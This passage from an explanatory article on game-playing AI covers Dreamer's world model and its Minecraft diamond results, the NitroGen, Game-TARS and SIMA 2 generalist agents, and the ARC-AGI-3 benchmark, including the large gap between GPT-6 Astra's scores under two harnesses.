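The first line updates the memory, and the second draws a prediction of the next code. The model also predicts the reward and whether the game will continue, so Dreamer can practise without the game. It starts from a real moment in its stored experience and runs the model up to 16 steps ahead, and the critic estimates the reward after that. The policy learns only from these predicted sequences, while real play supplies the data that keeps the model accurate. The 2018 Melee agent had a similar model but used it only to make up for its reaction delay.

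Tasks differ enormously in the size of their rewards, which is one reason why settings that work for one often fail for another. Dreamer compresses large numerical inputs with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9. It predicts rewards on a scale with similar spacing. The policy update is the usual one for a policy and a critic, with one extra division:

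Δθ = α × (R − V) / max(1, S) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. If returns in one game were spread over 500 points and Dreamer didn't divide them by S, its small bonus for randomness would hardly count, and the policy might stop exploring. When the agent has found almost no reward, S is close to zero and dividing by it would magnify meaningless differences, so the algorithm divides by 1 instead.

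| Benchmark | Tasks | Practice per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 57 | 200 million frames | Beat MuZero, a strong specialist |
| ProcGen (games with random levels) | 16 | 50 million frames | Beat the tuned specialists |
| DMLab (3D mazes and similar tasks) | 30 | 100 million frames | Beat agents with ten times the practice |
| Atari with two hours of play | 26 | 400,000 frames | Behind EfficientZero, ahead of the rest |
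| Simulated robots, from sensor readings | 20 | 1 million steps | Matched the best |
| Simulated robots, from images | 20 | 1 million steps | Beat the best |

Dreamer also did better than earlier methods on BSuite, a set of small diagnostic tests, and it found diamonds in Minecraft. This is strong evidence that one algorithm can learn many tasks with little adjustment. But each task still needed its own network, so learning one Atari game did not help it learn the next. The benchmarks also lack the main difficulty of a fighting game, an opponent that learns. The Atari set includes a boxing game and a driving game, but their opponents are scripted.

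### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft generates a new world for every game, and players can do what they like in it. To get a diamond, a player must first obtain a series of other items, from wood to an iron pickaxe. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get one. Dreamer received a 64 × 64-pixel image, its inventory and a few values such as its health. It earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in a game.

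The 11 earlier rewards were essential. Dreamer's discount factor was 0.997 and it acted 20 times a second, so a reward lost half its value in about 11.5 seconds. At the start of a game, a diamond 20 minutes away would be worth

0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³²

All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, though a trained agent does not necessarily find one every time it plays. The other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tested got no further than the iron pickaxe. The researchers equate 100 million steps with about 100 days in the game, but at 20 steps a second it is about 58. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor. Scientific American (2025) reports that Dreamer needs nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, but it may have mistaken computing time for playing time.

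Hafner and colleagues made two parts of the game easier. Dreamer could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke within a few steps. In the ordinary game, a player may have to hold the mouse button down for hundreds of steps to break one block. An untrained agent that picks among 25 actions at random would hold it for 400 steps with a probability of

(1/25)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁶⁰

Random exploration had likewise failed to find the long crouch that beat the first Melee agent. The researchers argue that holding a button is not what makes Minecraft interesting, which is fair, but Dreamer still found diamonds in a modified game. An earlier system, VPT, obtained diamonds without the faster block-breaking, but it learned from recordings of human play and used 720 graphics processors for nine days.

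Although Minecraft is open-ended, this task was not, because the designers chose the goal and rewarded each stage on the way to it. In Scientific American, the researcher Jeff Clune names killing the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome creature, as an even bigger target.

Dreamer's performance depended mostly on learning to predict its observations, and much less on learning to predict rewards. Hafner and colleagues suggest teaching future agents from internet video, which is plentiful but contains no rewards, and training a single world model for many domains. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) reports that a successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone.

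### One policy that plays many games

Developers of policies that play many games have relied mainly on recorded data. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used imitation learning to train one network on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. A program extracted the players' actions from the videos, and the network learned to reproduce them.

NitroGen had an average of less than 40 hours of video per game. Faynt learned from about 840,000 matches of Melee. If each match lasted three minutes, that would be 42,000 hours, slightly more than NitroGen had for all its games combined.

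Magne and colleagues report "strong competence" in fights in 3D action games, precise movement in 2D platform games and exploration of randomly generated worlds. They also built a benchmark to measure how well skill carries over between games. Competence is a much lower standard than beating a champion, which is hard to achieve by imitation alone because a network that copies public videos learns from whoever posted them. Hafner and colleagues make a related criticism of Gato, an earlier network that learned many tasks from expert demonstrations, saying that it could not improve by itself.

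*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance and Peking University, describes an agent that uses a keyboard and mouse as a person does, so the same actions work in any computer game. Its training data totaled more than 500 billion tokens, the small pieces into which language models divide text and other input. The data included recorded games, records of AI agents doing other computer tasks, and material combining text and images. The agent follows written instructions and reasons in words only some of the time, to save computation.

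The paper's main results are nearly human-level generalisation in web games the agent had not seen, twice the previous best success rate in Minecraft, and better scores than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in first-person shooting games. The web games are the most relevant because they test the same policy on new games. The other two results are harder to interpret. A doubled success rate could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. The three rival models are general-purpose systems not designed for fast shooting games, so beating them is more like beating a game's built-in opponent than a skilled player.

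Google DeepMind has also been working on a single agent for many games. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "generalist embodied agent for virtual worlds". "Embodied" means it acts through a body in the world, such as a game character.

These projects come closest to the champion matches in NitroGen's combat and Game-TARS's shooting games. Neither project's main results include a win over an expert at a fighting or driving game. Reinforcement learning might still turn a policy that plays many games competently into an expert at one, though perhaps it would then play the others less well. Faynt became much stronger when its developers added self-play to imitation, and VPT also used reinforcement learning after imitation.

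### Games without instructions

A policy that can play a thousand games may still be unable to learn a new one by itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built to test for this ability. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, and the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal. Levels get harder as they combine ideas from earlier ones, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They are turn-based, so quick reactions do not help.

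The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. It excluded games that did not meet this threshold. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human takes h actions to finish a level and the agent takes a, then

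level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the human earns 1% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. Suppose an agent matches the human on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 ≈ 47%

At the release in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, 0.50%. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level is worth at least 4%. Opus 4.6 therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels, by weight.

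All four are language models trained on large amounts of human writing, and have no direct connection to the self-play agents that beat champions at games. StochasticGoose, which had won a preview contest in the summer of 2025, was closer to those agents. It was a small network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and then tried those actions. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games and completed 18 levels. This score isn't comparable with the 0.50%, because the games were different. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the two best entries as informed search, which explored as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance.

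### 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features that also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

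These features had already made a large difference for an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. With both features enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, an eightfold increase within months. Many reports instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which is not a fair comparison because, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

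The higher figure may be better for comparing Astra with people, since a human player also remembers the reasoning behind the last move. ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't suggest that it contains hints about the games, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers suspect the record scores owe more to "heavy prompt optimization" than to general intelligence. By contrast, one harness with hand-made strategies raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

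With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It did so by building a model of each game. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and the moves it planned. When a third harness let it run code, it wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Dreamer also learns a model of its environment, but it needs up to millions of steps of practice, whereas Astra could draw on what it had learned before it saw the game.

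The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its human testers much less, about $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each one they completed.

Practice on similar games could have contributed to the score. The foundation believes that developers' training data, by accident or by design, covered its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Google model that correctly used the benchmarks' colour numbering although the prompt had not mentioned it. For the new benchmark, the foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones. This rules out simple memorisation, but a developer could still generate thousands of games in the same format and train on them. Scores on the public games can't show whether such practice helped, because a program that replays recorded human moves gets 100% on them.

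### What the champions share with general models

One view is that winning at one game is not evidence of open-ended ability, and the agents' results support this view well. Both the early Gran Turismo agent and the first Melee agent did much worse when their developers changed the track or the characters. StochasticGoose's result also suggests that trial and error from scratch is a slow way to learn a new game, since the agent had to search for solutions that people reach in a few minutes.

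The opposing view is that the learning method matters most, and that it now helps train general models. Hafner and colleagues call reinforcement learning a key component in improving language models beyond what their original training data demonstrates. The best evidence comes from the foundation's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In March 2026, language models without added reasoning still did poorly on it, while models that reason at length before answering had made rapid progress. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train that reasoning. But reasoning models also do more computing per answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. A cleaner test would run the same model on unfamiliar games before and after reinforcement learning, with the same harness and amount of computing.

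Even if the method deserves much of the credit, Astra's training has more in common with Faynt's than with a larger version of the 2017 Melee agent's. A language model begins by learning to predict human writing, much as Faynt began with human games.

Both views can be right, because one is about the trained agent and the other is about the method. Sophy's win over four leading drivers showed that reinforcement learning can exceed human skill when an agent can make many attempts and the result is easy to score, but it was no evidence that Sophy could do anything else. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a similar condition for reasoning models, which it says can automate work where they know enough about the subject and have an exact way to check their answers. Much open-ended work has no such check, and neither did Sophy's sportsmanship, which people had to judge.

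Astra's score does not show that it could win a fight or a race, either. The benchmark's games are turn-based and deterministic, and have no human opponent. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it is not claiming Astra has general intelligence.
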